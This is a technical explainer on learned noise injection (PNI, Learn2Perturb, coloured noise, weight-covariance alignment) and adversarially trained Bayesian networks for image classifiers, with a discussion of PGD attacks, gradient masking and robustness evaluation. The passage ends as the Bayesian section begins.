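# Trained noise layers and Bayesian weights in adversarially trained networks: how to build them and how to test their robustness

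## Background: adversarial training and networks with random outputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier mislabel it. Neural networks that classify images are very vulnerable to such inputs. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The defence with the best record is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights.

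Some researchers have added randomness to adversarially trained networks. These networks draw fresh noise every time they run, and training sets how much noise each part gets. The two best-known designs are parametric noise injection (PNI) (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) and Adv-BNN (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), which learns a probability distribution over every weight. Both papers reported higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone. Whether such gains are real depends on how the attack handles noise that changes on every run.

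### Attacks within a fixed radius

Write $x$ for an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ for its correct label, $f(x; w)$ for a network with weights $w$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ and may change no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

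Most experiments on noise defences use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of why such small changes matter. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and an attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up. The sum shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so if every weight has size 0.1, the shift at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ is about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the sum by only about 0.17.

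Any claim about robustness depends on how much the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines white-box access to mean that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values that the network will draw at test time.

With white-box access the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that hurts the network most, at least locally. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of full size in that direction:

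$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x; w), y)\big).$$

One step is exact if the loss is linear in the pixels. For deep networks it usually isn't, and a better attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). With step size $a$ and steps $k = 0, \dots, K-1$,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + a \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}; w), y)\big)\Big),$$

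where $\Pi$ clips each pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) A common setting is $K = 7$ with $a = 2/255$. Seven such steps could cover 14/255, so the attack has room to reach the edge of the allowed range and then correct its course. The attacker normally starts from a random point inside the range and can restart several times, keeping the worst result.

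In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images to see whether restarts would find much higher losses than a single run. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same. From these results, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture concerns deterministic networks, where computing the gradient at a given point always gives the same result.

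### Adversarial training and what its scores mean

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single objective:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta; w), y\big) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the loss gradient at the images PGD returns. By Danskin's theorem, this gradient gives a descent direction if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly in a deep network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. With $K = 7$ PGD steps, each weight update needs eight gradient calculations, compared with one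 in ordinary training.

Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at a large radius, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but showed no robustness to PGD.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with seven-step PGD at a radius of 8/255, scored as follows:

| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
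|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same architecture reaches 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, about eight points more than after adversarial training. A gap of this size is typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the adversarially trained ones averaged 7.59 points lower in clean accuracy.

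The four rows describe one fixed network, and its accuracy falls as the attack improves. The ideal measure would be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run a specific attack, so robust accuracy here always means the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. Finding an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that image, but when a search finds none, a better search might still succeed.

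Measured robust accuracy can exceed true robust accuracy by more than the improvement a paper claims. The leaderboard's best network scores 73.71% at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Another entry adds a module called MeanSparse to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of about 1.5 points. An attack that takes the module into account lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the module.

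Adversarial training has held up well under this kind of scrutiny. RobustBench lists the Mądry method at 44.04% robust accuracy, slightly below the 45.8% reported in 2017. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven seemed robust because their gradients misled the attack. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Any proposed addition to adversarial training therefore has to improve on a baseline that is already hard to break.

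### Networks with random outputs

A random network is a function $f(x; w, z)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ contains all trained parameters, including any learned noise levels, and the vector $z$ contains every random number the network uses in one run. One sample of $z$ is a noise draw. For a fixed $z$, $f(\cdot\,; w, z)$ is a deterministic network with ordinary gradients. A random classifier is therefore a large family of deterministic networks, and each run uses one of them, determined by $z$.

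This notation covers noise in all the usual places. Let $g$ be a deterministic network and $\sigma$ a noise level.

- With noise on the input, $f(x; w, z) = g(x + \sigma z; w)$.
- With noise on the activations, the layer with index $l$ computes $h_l = g_l(h_{l-1} + \sigma_l z_l; w_l)$, and $z$ is the list of all the $z_l$.
- With noise on the weights, $f(x; w, z) = g(x; \mu + \sigma \odot z)$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element, $\mu$ holds the average weights, and $w$ consists of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

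PNI can inject noise in any of the three positions. Adv-BNN is a case of weight noise, with $\sigma$ learned separately for every weight.

Such a network can answer a query from a single run or by averaging its outputs over $m$ noise draws. The answer can differ from run to run, so "classified correctly" has no obvious meaning. Croce and colleagues gave this as one reason for keeping randomised classifiers off their leaderboard. They also knew of no standard attack that tests such classifiers reliably. These designs have therefore never undergone the common test that produced the figures above.

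### Random self-ensemble, with noise set by hand

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposed random self-ensemble (RSE), the forerunner of trained noise. RSE places a noise layer before each convolution layer to add Gaussian noise to its input. The noise has one standard deviation before the first convolution and another before all the rest. Each training step draws new noise. At test time, the network runs several times and averages its predicted probabilities.

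The noise has to be present during training. When Liu and colleagues added it only at test time, accuracy on clean images fell to about 20%. There is also a reason why training on single draws should help the average. Write $f_y$ for the probability that the network gives to the correct label. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log f_y(x; w, z)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_z\big[f_y(x; w, z)\big].$$

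Training reduces the loss on the left side, which is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction on the right. In practice, clean accuracy stopped improving at about ten draws, though the main experiments used 50.

RSE did well in its original tests, which did not combine it with adversarial training. The tests used the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest distortion that causes an error, with no fixed radius. A constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error. Liu and colleagues adjusted the attack's objective to account for RSE's randomness. On CIFAR-10, with the standard VGG16 architecture, RSE kept 90.00% accuracy at $c = 0.01$ and 34.75% at $c = 0.2$, compared with 30.38% and 2.19% for the undefended network. PGD adversarial training did slightly better than RSE but took about ten times as long.

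It is less clear why RSE should work. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried training with random input noise on handwritten digits. Error on FGSM examples was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without noise and 17.9% after adversarial training. The noise failed because of the cancellation described earlier, which means that random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. RSE instead adds noise at every convolution and keeps it at test time. Its inventors argued that training with noise penalises a network for reacting sharply to its input. A second-order expansion of the loss produces a penalty on curvature, but their step from curvature to sensitivity assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. They also said that the test-time noise is partly meant to disturb the gradient and so fool attacks that rely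 on it.

Liu and colleagues tested four pairs of noise standard deviations on VGG16: (0, 0), (0.05, 0.02), (0.1, 0.05) and (0.2, 0.1), where the first number is the level at the input. More noise improved accuracy against strong attacks but lowered it against weak ones, and they chose (0.2, 0.1). For a second architecture, ResNeXt, they used (0.1, 0.1) instead.

Two noise levels are easy enough to tune by trial and error, but a separate level for each layer is much harder. With four candidate values in each of 20 layers, there are about $10^{12}$ combinations, and each would need its own training run. Rakin and colleagues judged that choosing each layer's noise level this way was not practically feasible, even with a validation set, so they made the noise level a parameter and learned it by gradient descent. Adv-BNN is also motivated by the view that adding noise blindly to every layer is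 not the best use of randomness.

### Gradient masking and the question of the matched baseline

Gradient masking makes a network appear robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples still exist. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. They showed that an attacker can get round these defences by training a substitute network to imitate the defended one, attacking the substitute, and using the resulting images on the defended network. Noise can also mask gradients. The definition in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) includes gradients that are "too noisy" and covers unintentional masking. In a random network, a PGD step that uses one noise draw follows the gradient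 for that draw, but the prediction then uses other draws. Athalye and colleagues called these stochastic gradients and countered them with the averaged-gradient attack, or expectation over transformation (EOT), which estimates each step from many draws.

A noise layer can raise robust accuracy in two ways. It may change what the network learns so that fewer adversarial examples exist, or it may make the existing ones harder for a particular attack to find. Accuracy under ordinary PGD doesn't distinguish between these effects. To separate them, we need an attack that accounts for the randomness and a matched baseline with the same architecture but no noise, adversarially trained and tuned with equal care. We can then test whether a network with trained randomness still beats its baseline under that attack.

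## Injecting noise and learning how much to use

PNI learns the noise levels that are set by trial and error in random self-ensemble. Among later designs, Learn2Perturb learns a separate level for every feature, while coloured noise injection and weight-covariance alignment allow the noise on different elements to be correlated. The difficulty with all of these methods is that training tends to remove the noise when the network can adjust it.

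### The PNI layer

Take any tensor (an array of numbers) $v_l$ in layer $l$. It can hold the layer's weights, its input or its output. PNI replaces each element $v_{l,i}$ with

$$\tilde v_{l,i} = v_{l,i} + \alpha_l\,\eta_{l,i}, \qquad \eta_{l,i} \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_l^2),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the elements of $v_l$ and $\alpha_l$ is the noise coefficient. On every run the layer computes $\sigma_l$, draws a new $\eta$ for each element, and uses the noisy tensor in place of the clean one. In the notation of the previous section, $\eta_{l,i} = \sigma_l z_{l,i}$.

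Anyone who builds the layer from the preprint should correct its formula for $\sigma_l$, which omits a square. The intended formula is

$$\sigma_l = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (v_{l,i} - \mu_l)^2},$$

where $\mu_l$ is the mean of the $N$ elements. Without the square the sum is always zero, because deviations from a mean cancel, and the layer would inject no noise at all. In the published version, from the CVPR conference in 2019, Rakin and colleagues dropped the formula and wrote only that the noise has the same variance as $v_l$.

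Because the noise scales with the standard deviation of the tensor, $\alpha_l$ is a relative level. At 0.25, the noise on a weight has a quarter of the standard deviation of the layer's weights. Doubling all the weights also doubles the noise, so the network can't make the noise relatively smaller by scaling up its weights. But noise of a fixed size, as in random self-ensemble, matters less when activations are larger.

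By default each layer has a single coefficient, so a ResNet-20, the 20-layer residual network used in most of the PNI experiments, gains 20 parameters on top of its 269,722. Each coefficient starts at 0.25 in the paper and in the released code, *noise_layer.py*. The code also has an option for one coefficient per channel.

The gradient for $\alpha_l$ follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_l} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_{l,i}}\,\eta_{l,i}.$$

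Backpropagation treats the drawn noise as a constant. If the draw pushed the elements in directions that raise the loss, the summed gradient is positive and the update lowers a positive $\alpha_l$, and if the draw lowered the loss, $\alpha_l$ rises. Rakin and colleagues train $\alpha_l$ by gradient descent with momentum, as they do the weights, but leave out weight decay because it pulls parameters towards zero and would drive $\alpha_l$ there too.

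Training minimises an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones:

$$L_{\text{ens}} = 0.5\,L\big(f(x; w, z), y\big) + 0.5\,L\big(f(\hat x; w, z), y\big).$$

PGD produces the attacked image $\hat x$ with the noise switched on, so the training attack is a single-draw attack. Rakin and colleagues also had PGD attack the network's own prediction for the clean image instead of the true label, because a perturbation computed from the true label can carry information about it that the network could learn to use.

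### Why learned noise collapses

Under ordinary training, on clean images only, the coefficients shrink to almost nothing. Rakin and colleagues explained this as overfitting: the optimiser prefers noise-free weights because they fit the training data more closely. A second-order expansion makes the point more exactly. For small noise, the average loss is

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[L(v + \alpha\eta)\big] \approx L(v) + \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial v_i^2}.$$

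The first-order term is missing because the noise averages to zero. The training loss curves upwards near a minimum, so the sum is positive and the noise increases the loss. Gradient descent removes the extra loss by shrinking $\alpha$, and no term in the objective counteracts this.

Adversarial training can preserve some of the noise, but only if the training attack includes it. Rakin and colleagues used three methods to train a ResNet-20 with weight noise on CIFAR-10. The first table lists the learned coefficients by layer, starting from the input, and the second gives test accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

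| Training | Conv0 | Conv1.0 | Conv1.1 | Conv1.2 | Conv1.3 | Other 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001–0.009 |
| Adversarial, noise off in the training attack | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 5.856 | 0.000–0.006 |
| Adversarial, noise on in the training attack | 0.146 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.771 | 0.001–0.033 |

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
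|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 14.08% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, noise off in the training attack | 71.00% | 26.34% | 18.11% |
| Adversarial, noise on in the training attack | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |

Even in the successful run, most of the noise disappeared. It remained mainly in the first five convolutions, and only Conv1.3 ended above its starting value of 0.25. In the other 15 layers, the standard deviation of the noise was at most 3.3% of that of the weights.

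Leaving the noise out of the training attack ruined the network. One coefficient grew to 5.856, making the noise in that layer almost six times the spread of its weights, while the other 19 collapsed. Rakin and colleagues thought the cause was probably a gradient explosion. Another cause may be that an attack on the noise-free network produces images tuned to exactly those weights, so any noise in the weight update disrupts the attack. The gradient would then increase $\alpha$ even if the network had become no more robust.

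It is less clear why noise survives when the attack does include it. Rakin and colleagues described an equilibrium between too much noise, which hurts accuracy on all images, and too little, which gives no regularisation and leaves the network open to attack. But the update for $\alpha$ holds the attacked image fixed, as adversarial training normally does, so its gradient doesn't account for how a different $\alpha$ would change the next attack. The gradient depends only on whether noise raises or lowers the loss on images that PGD has already made with other draws. PGD has pushed the loss up for those draws, and a fresh draw may undo part of the increase. If training keeps the noise partly because it disrupts a single-draw attack in this way, a test with the same kind of attack will overstate the benefit.

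### Noise on weights, inputs and activations

Rakin and colleagues compared six placements on the same ResNet-20, all with adversarial training. The PNI figures are averages over five trials.

| Where the noise goes | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (adversarial training) | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| Network input | 85.10% | 50.78% | 43.25% |
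| Layer outputs | 85.22% | 51.41% | 43.83% |
| Layer inputs | 84.66% | 51.26% | 43.63% |
| Weights and layer outputs | 85.12% | 51.15% | 43.57% |
| Weights and layer inputs | 84.33% | 51.14% | 43.80% |

In the main result, shown in the second row, weight noise raised accuracy under PGD by 6.8 points, from 39.14% to 45.94%, and clean accuracy by about one point. These figures are the same in the preprint and the CVPR version.

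Rakin and colleagues admitted that the advantage of weight noise is hard to explain. Their intuition is that weight noise disturbs a single connection, while activation noise disturbs everything a unit sends onwards. The other results in the table are harder to explain as regularisation inside the network. Adding activation noise to weight noise made the result worse, and noise on the input alone, with one coefficient for the whole network, produced 4.1 of the 6.8 points.

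The gain also varied widely with the size of the network. It was 1.4 points for a 32-layer ResNet, 7.7 for a 44-layer one, and 3.0 for a ResNet-20 with four times the channels, where PNI reached 49.1%. Clean accuracy did not always improve. On the 44-layer network, it fell from 85.9% to 84.7%. Adding noise raised the average distortion that the C&W attack needed to cause an error from 2.39 to 2.62 on the larger ResNet-18, but barely changed it on the wide ResNet-20, from 1.97 to 1.95.

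These accuracies come from attacks that use one noise draw per gradient. Rakin and colleagues ran a set of checks for gradient masking and concluded that it was not the main cause of the gain. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that PNI does worse than its baseline under PGD with averaged gradients.

### Learn2Perturb: a reward for noise

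In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) tried to stop the noise from collapsing. They tracked the average noise parameter of a ResNet-18 during training with PNI and saw it fall close to zero. They argued that PNI users therefore have to choose the number of epochs (passes through the training data) carefully, since longer training leaves less noise.

Learn2Perturb adds noise to the activations:

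$$h_l = g_l(h_{l-1}; w_l) + \theta_l \odot z_l, \qquad z_l \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

Here $\theta_l$ has one entry for each element of the layer's output, and each entry is itself a standard deviation, unrelated to the spread of the activations. In their ResNets, Jeddi and colleagues placed the noise only at the end of each residual block, just before the activation function, to save parameters. A ResNet-20 with the usual layer sizes still has 86,016 noise parameters, compared with 20 for PNI.

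For the first 20 epochs the network trains without noise. After that, two updates alternate. One adjusts the weights with $\theta$ fixed and the noise on. The other adjusts $\theta$ with the weights fixed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - r\,\nabla_\theta L - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta g(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) = -\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau},$$

where $r$ is the learning rate and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$. The last term is the reward for noise. Differentiating $g$ shows that it raises each entry by $\gamma/(2\tau\sqrt\theta)$ per update, which is ten times as much at $\theta = 0.01$ as at $\theta = 1$. The term therefore acts most strongly on noise that is about to vanish. As a last safeguard, the algorithm resets any entry that falls below a floor $\theta_{\min}$ to the floor.

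The divisor $\tau$ grows with the number of epochs as a harmonic series, $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, so the reward fades and the network can settle. It fades slowly. Jeddi and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, 330 of them with noise, and by the end $\tau$ is only about 6.4. (Their printed formula for $\tau$ divides by zero at one epoch, so an implementer has to work from the verbal description.)

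As in PNI, the loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked images. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD at 8/255, including a variant in which only the reward moves $\theta$ and the classification loss has no influence on it:

| Network | Defence | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Adversarial training | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| | PNI | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| | Learn2Perturb, reward only | 81.15% | 50.23% |
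| | Learn2Perturb | 83.62% | 51.13% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 85.46% | 43.9% |
| | PNI | 87.21% | 49.42% |
| | Learn2Perturb, reward only | 82.46% | 53.33% |
| | Learn2Perturb | 85.30% | 56.06% |

Jeddi and colleagues reported that Learn2Perturb beat PNI by 4 to 7 points under FGSM and PGD. In the PGD figures above, the advantage is 5.2 points for ResNet-20 and 6.6 for ResNet-18, but clean accuracy is one to two points lower. Their comparison at three other depths is unreliable because the entry 54.62 ± 0.06 appears in six cells of the table, across two methods and three networks. This looks like a copying error, and another table gives 54.84% for one of the same networks. The margin was much wider under a stricter version of the C&W attack, which counts only confident errors: Learn2Perturb kept 34.8% accuracy and PNI 0.8%.

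The noise in the reward-only variant never responds to the classification loss, yet this variant achieved 11.1 of the 12.0 points that the full method gained over adversarial training on ResNet-20, and 9.4 of 12.2 on ResNet-18. Most of the gain seems to come from having plenty of noise, and little from learning where the noise should go. This fits the worry about PNI, because more noise also makes a single-draw gradient less useful to an attacker. Learning mainly improved clean accuracy, which was 2.5 to 2.8 points higher in the full method.

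### Coloured noise: letting weights vary together

In PNI and Learn2Perturb the noise on one element is independent of the noise on every other. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, kept PNI's adversarial training but made the noise correlated, or "coloured". For a tensor with $N$ elements, the noise has the covariance matrix

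$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal with non-negative entries and $V$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns. To draw the noise, the layer samples two independent standard Gaussian vectors, $z_D$ with $N$ entries and $z_C$ with $M$, and computes

$$n = \Lambda^{1/2} z_D + V z_C.$$

The first term adds independent noise to each element. In the second, each column of $V$ is a pattern of changes across the whole tensor, and one random number sets how strongly that pattern appears in a given run. Both $\Lambda$ and $V$ are learned during training. When $M = 0$, only the independent noise remains, so Zheltonozhskii and colleagues treated PNI as the rank-zero case.

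A small $M$ keeps the number of parameters manageable. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, and a full covariance matrix for them would have about 680 million free entries. With $M = 5$, the value used in the main experiments, $\Lambda$ and $V$ together have 221,184 entries. Raising the rank too far reduced accuracy, probably because of the extra parameters.

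On ResNet-20, coloured weight noise reached 48.84% accuracy under 7-step PGD, compared with 46.11% for PNI in the same set of experiments, averaged over ten runs each. Its clean accuracy was 78.48%, compared with 82.84% for PNI, so it gained 2.7 points on attacked images but lost 4.4 on clean ones. The rerun of PNI reproduced the robust accuracy that Rakin and colleagues had published, but its clean accuracy was a point below that of adversarial training, whereas they had reported a gain of a point.

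The trade-off was better on WideResNet-28-4, a larger network. Under 10-step PGD, coloured noise scored 55.76% and PNI 53.34%, with almost equal clean accuracy. Adversarial training without noise scored only 38.58%, a suspiciously weak baseline given that the much smaller ResNet-20 reached 39.14%. The results also depend on the attack being short. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps, the accuracy of coloured weight noise levelled off at about 33%.

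In their WideResNet, noise grew during training, the opposite of PNI's problem. Convergence became very slow, and they had to add weight decay on $V$ to limit the noise. Noise therefore doesn't always collapse under adversarial training, and a setting that preserves it in one architecture may let it grow too large in another.

### Weight-covariance alignment: shaping noise to the classifier

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, dropped adversarial training altogether. Weight-covariance alignment (WCA) adds noise in one place, the features that enter the final linear layer:

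$$h(x) = W\big(f(x) + z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = LL^\top.$$

In this formula, $f$ is the whole network before the final layer. Training adjusts the lower-triangular matrix $L$, and writing $\Sigma$ as $LL^\top$ guarantees a valid covariance after every update. An extra layer first compresses the features, to 32 dimensions for a ten-class task, to keep the full covariance matrix small.

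The design comes from a bound for two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single weight vector $w$. The score $h(x)$ is Gaussian with mean $w^\top f(x) + b$ and variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, so the probability of an error is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-y\,(w^\top f(x) + b)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Suppose an attack within the radius can move the noise-free score by at most $\Delta$. The slope of $\Phi$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the attack can raise the probability of an error by at most

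$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

More noise along the direction of $w$ makes this bound smaller. WCA therefore rewards such noise for each of the $C$ classes and minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} - \sum_{i=1}^{C} \ln\big(w_i^\top \Sigma w_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The logarithm keeps the reward from outgrowing the classification loss. Eustratiadis and colleagues also applied a penalty with strength $\lambda$ to both the final layer and the covariance, which prevents the network from increasing the reward just by enlarging its parameters. WCA adds to PNI a reward that depends on the direction of the noise as well as its size, and a theorem to motivate that reward.

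The theorem bounds only the gap between clean error and error under attack, and a small gap doesn't imply robustness. A classifier with so much noise that it guesses at random has no gap at all. For a single image whose noise-free score has the correct sign with margin $m$, an attack that achieves the full shift $\Delta$ gives an error probability of $\Phi\big((\Delta - m)/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\big)$. If $m$ exceeds $\Delta$, the noise-free classifier already withstands the attack, and noise introduces errors. If $m$ is smaller than $\Delta$, noise on the final features makes the classification correct some of the time, but the error probability stays above one half. A large gain in accuracy under attack would therefore have to come from training with noise producing a better $f$, which the theorem doesn't address.

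On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, WCA's reported accuracy was 71.4% under 10-step PGD with gradients averaged over 50 noise draws, and 93.2% on clean images. The same network without a defence scored 3.9% under PGD. With independent noise instead of correlated noise, the PGD score was 55.9%, which is 15.5 points lower. When Eustratiadis and colleagues froze a trained network and then learned the noise, they got 41.6%, so the noise and weights had to train together. Adding adversarial training did not help, giving 70.4% under PGD and lower clean accuracy.

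Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the 71.4%. The Square attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that work, without using gradients. At 8/255 it cut accuracy to 49.0%, while PGD with 100 restarts cut it only to 71.2%. An attack with useful gradients should do better than a random search, so this ordering is a classic sign of gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD also fell only from 73.2% at a radius of 1/255 to 69.7% at 16/255. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, the same group (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) later used a stronger gradient attack to cut WCA's accuracy at 8/255 to 37.6%.

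### Choices for a builder

The network has to train with the noise wherever it is added, as in random self-ensemble. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), test-time noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

The evidence on location is mixed. The same study found that high robustness required noise in every layer, whereas training left PNI's noise mostly in layers near the input, and WCA adds noise only to the last features. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested noise in one layer at a time on a small network that classifies greyscale pictures of clothing. They recorded how a layer's activations changed when they attacked the input, gave the noise the covariance of those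 changes instead of learning it, and retrained the later layers on clean images. Noise in the convolutional layers always worked better than noise in the fully connected ones.

Weight noise is also harder to draw separately for each image than activation noise, because the whole batch shares one weight tensor. A simple implementation therefore gives every image in the batch the same draw. A linear layer can avoid this by drawing the noise at its output, separately for each image, because independent noise of standard deviation $s$ on the weights changes each output by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $s\lVert x\rVert$, where $x$ is the layer's input. *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity of this kind to give every training image its own noise.

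Finer control over the noise has not reliably improved results. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet with one PNI coefficient per layer, per channel or per weight. Under 10-step PGD at 2/255, the per-layer version did best, scoring 70.26% against 68.92% per channel and 68.74% per weight. At 4/255, the per-weight version did best, scoring 63.40% against 60.60% per layer and 60.38% per channel. Leblanc and colleagues found that using the same noise level everywhere, with a single noisy pass per update, gave most of the benefit of more elaborate schemes, but they used ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and measured generalisation, not robustness. Giving every feature its own noise level, as Learn2Perturb does, also ties the network to one image size.

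Correlated noise has somewhat better support, but its value depends on the layer. Preble and colleagues added noise with the full covariance after the second convolution and measured 54% accuracy under a strong variant of PGD at a radius of 0.10, compared with 37% when they kept only the separate variances and 26% for noise of equal size everywhere. After the first convolution, separate variances did best, with 56% against 49% for the full covariance. Estimating the covariance from activation changes caused by plain Gaussian noise on the images gave almost the same protection as estimating it from an attack.

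To stop the noise from collapsing, a builder can exempt it from weight decay and keep it on in the training attack, as in PNI, or add an explicit reward for noise, as in Learn2Perturb and WCA. Eustratiadis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that PNI also has a noise-promoting term, but the loss that Rakin and colleagues published contains only the two classification terms, so it is safer not to rely on one. An explicit reward raises the noise whether or not robustness improves, and a higher score under a single-draw attack isn't enough to tell whether it did. The simplest alternative is to fix the noise from measurements, as Preble and colleagues did, and tune only its overall strength. With any learned scheme, it helps to log each layer's noise level during training, because an average would hide failures like the PNI run in which one coefficient exploded and 19 vanished.

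The noise itself adds little computation. Rakin and colleagues called the overhead of PNI negligible, which is true relative to adversarial training. Most of the computation goes into the training attack. With seven PGD steps and a loss on both clean and attacked images, each weight update takes nine gradient calculations, and Learn2Perturb then adds a separate update for its noise parameters. WCA needs one gradient calculation per update because it trains on clean images. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) also avoids adversarial examples. It adds Gaussian noise to the first layer only and approximates how that noise spreads through the network. This gives a formula for the loss that needs no random sampling and can be used to train the noise variance directly. The reported robustness is similar to that of adversarial training, but an attacker can use the same formula to calculate a gradient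 that already accounts for the noise.

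## Training a Bayesian network on adversarial examples

PNI and its successors add noise to a network whose weights are otherwise fixed. Adv-BNN starts from a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Its layers also add Gaussian noise to the weights, as PNI's do, but a rule from statistical theory sets how much noise each weight should get. Adversarial training is hard to reconcile with that theory, and researchers disagree about whether the trained network is still Bayesian.

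### From one set of weights to a distribution

Training normally finds one set of weights $w$ that fits the training data $D$, which consist of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Many other settings usually fit about as well. Bayesian inference keeps all of them and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

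$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

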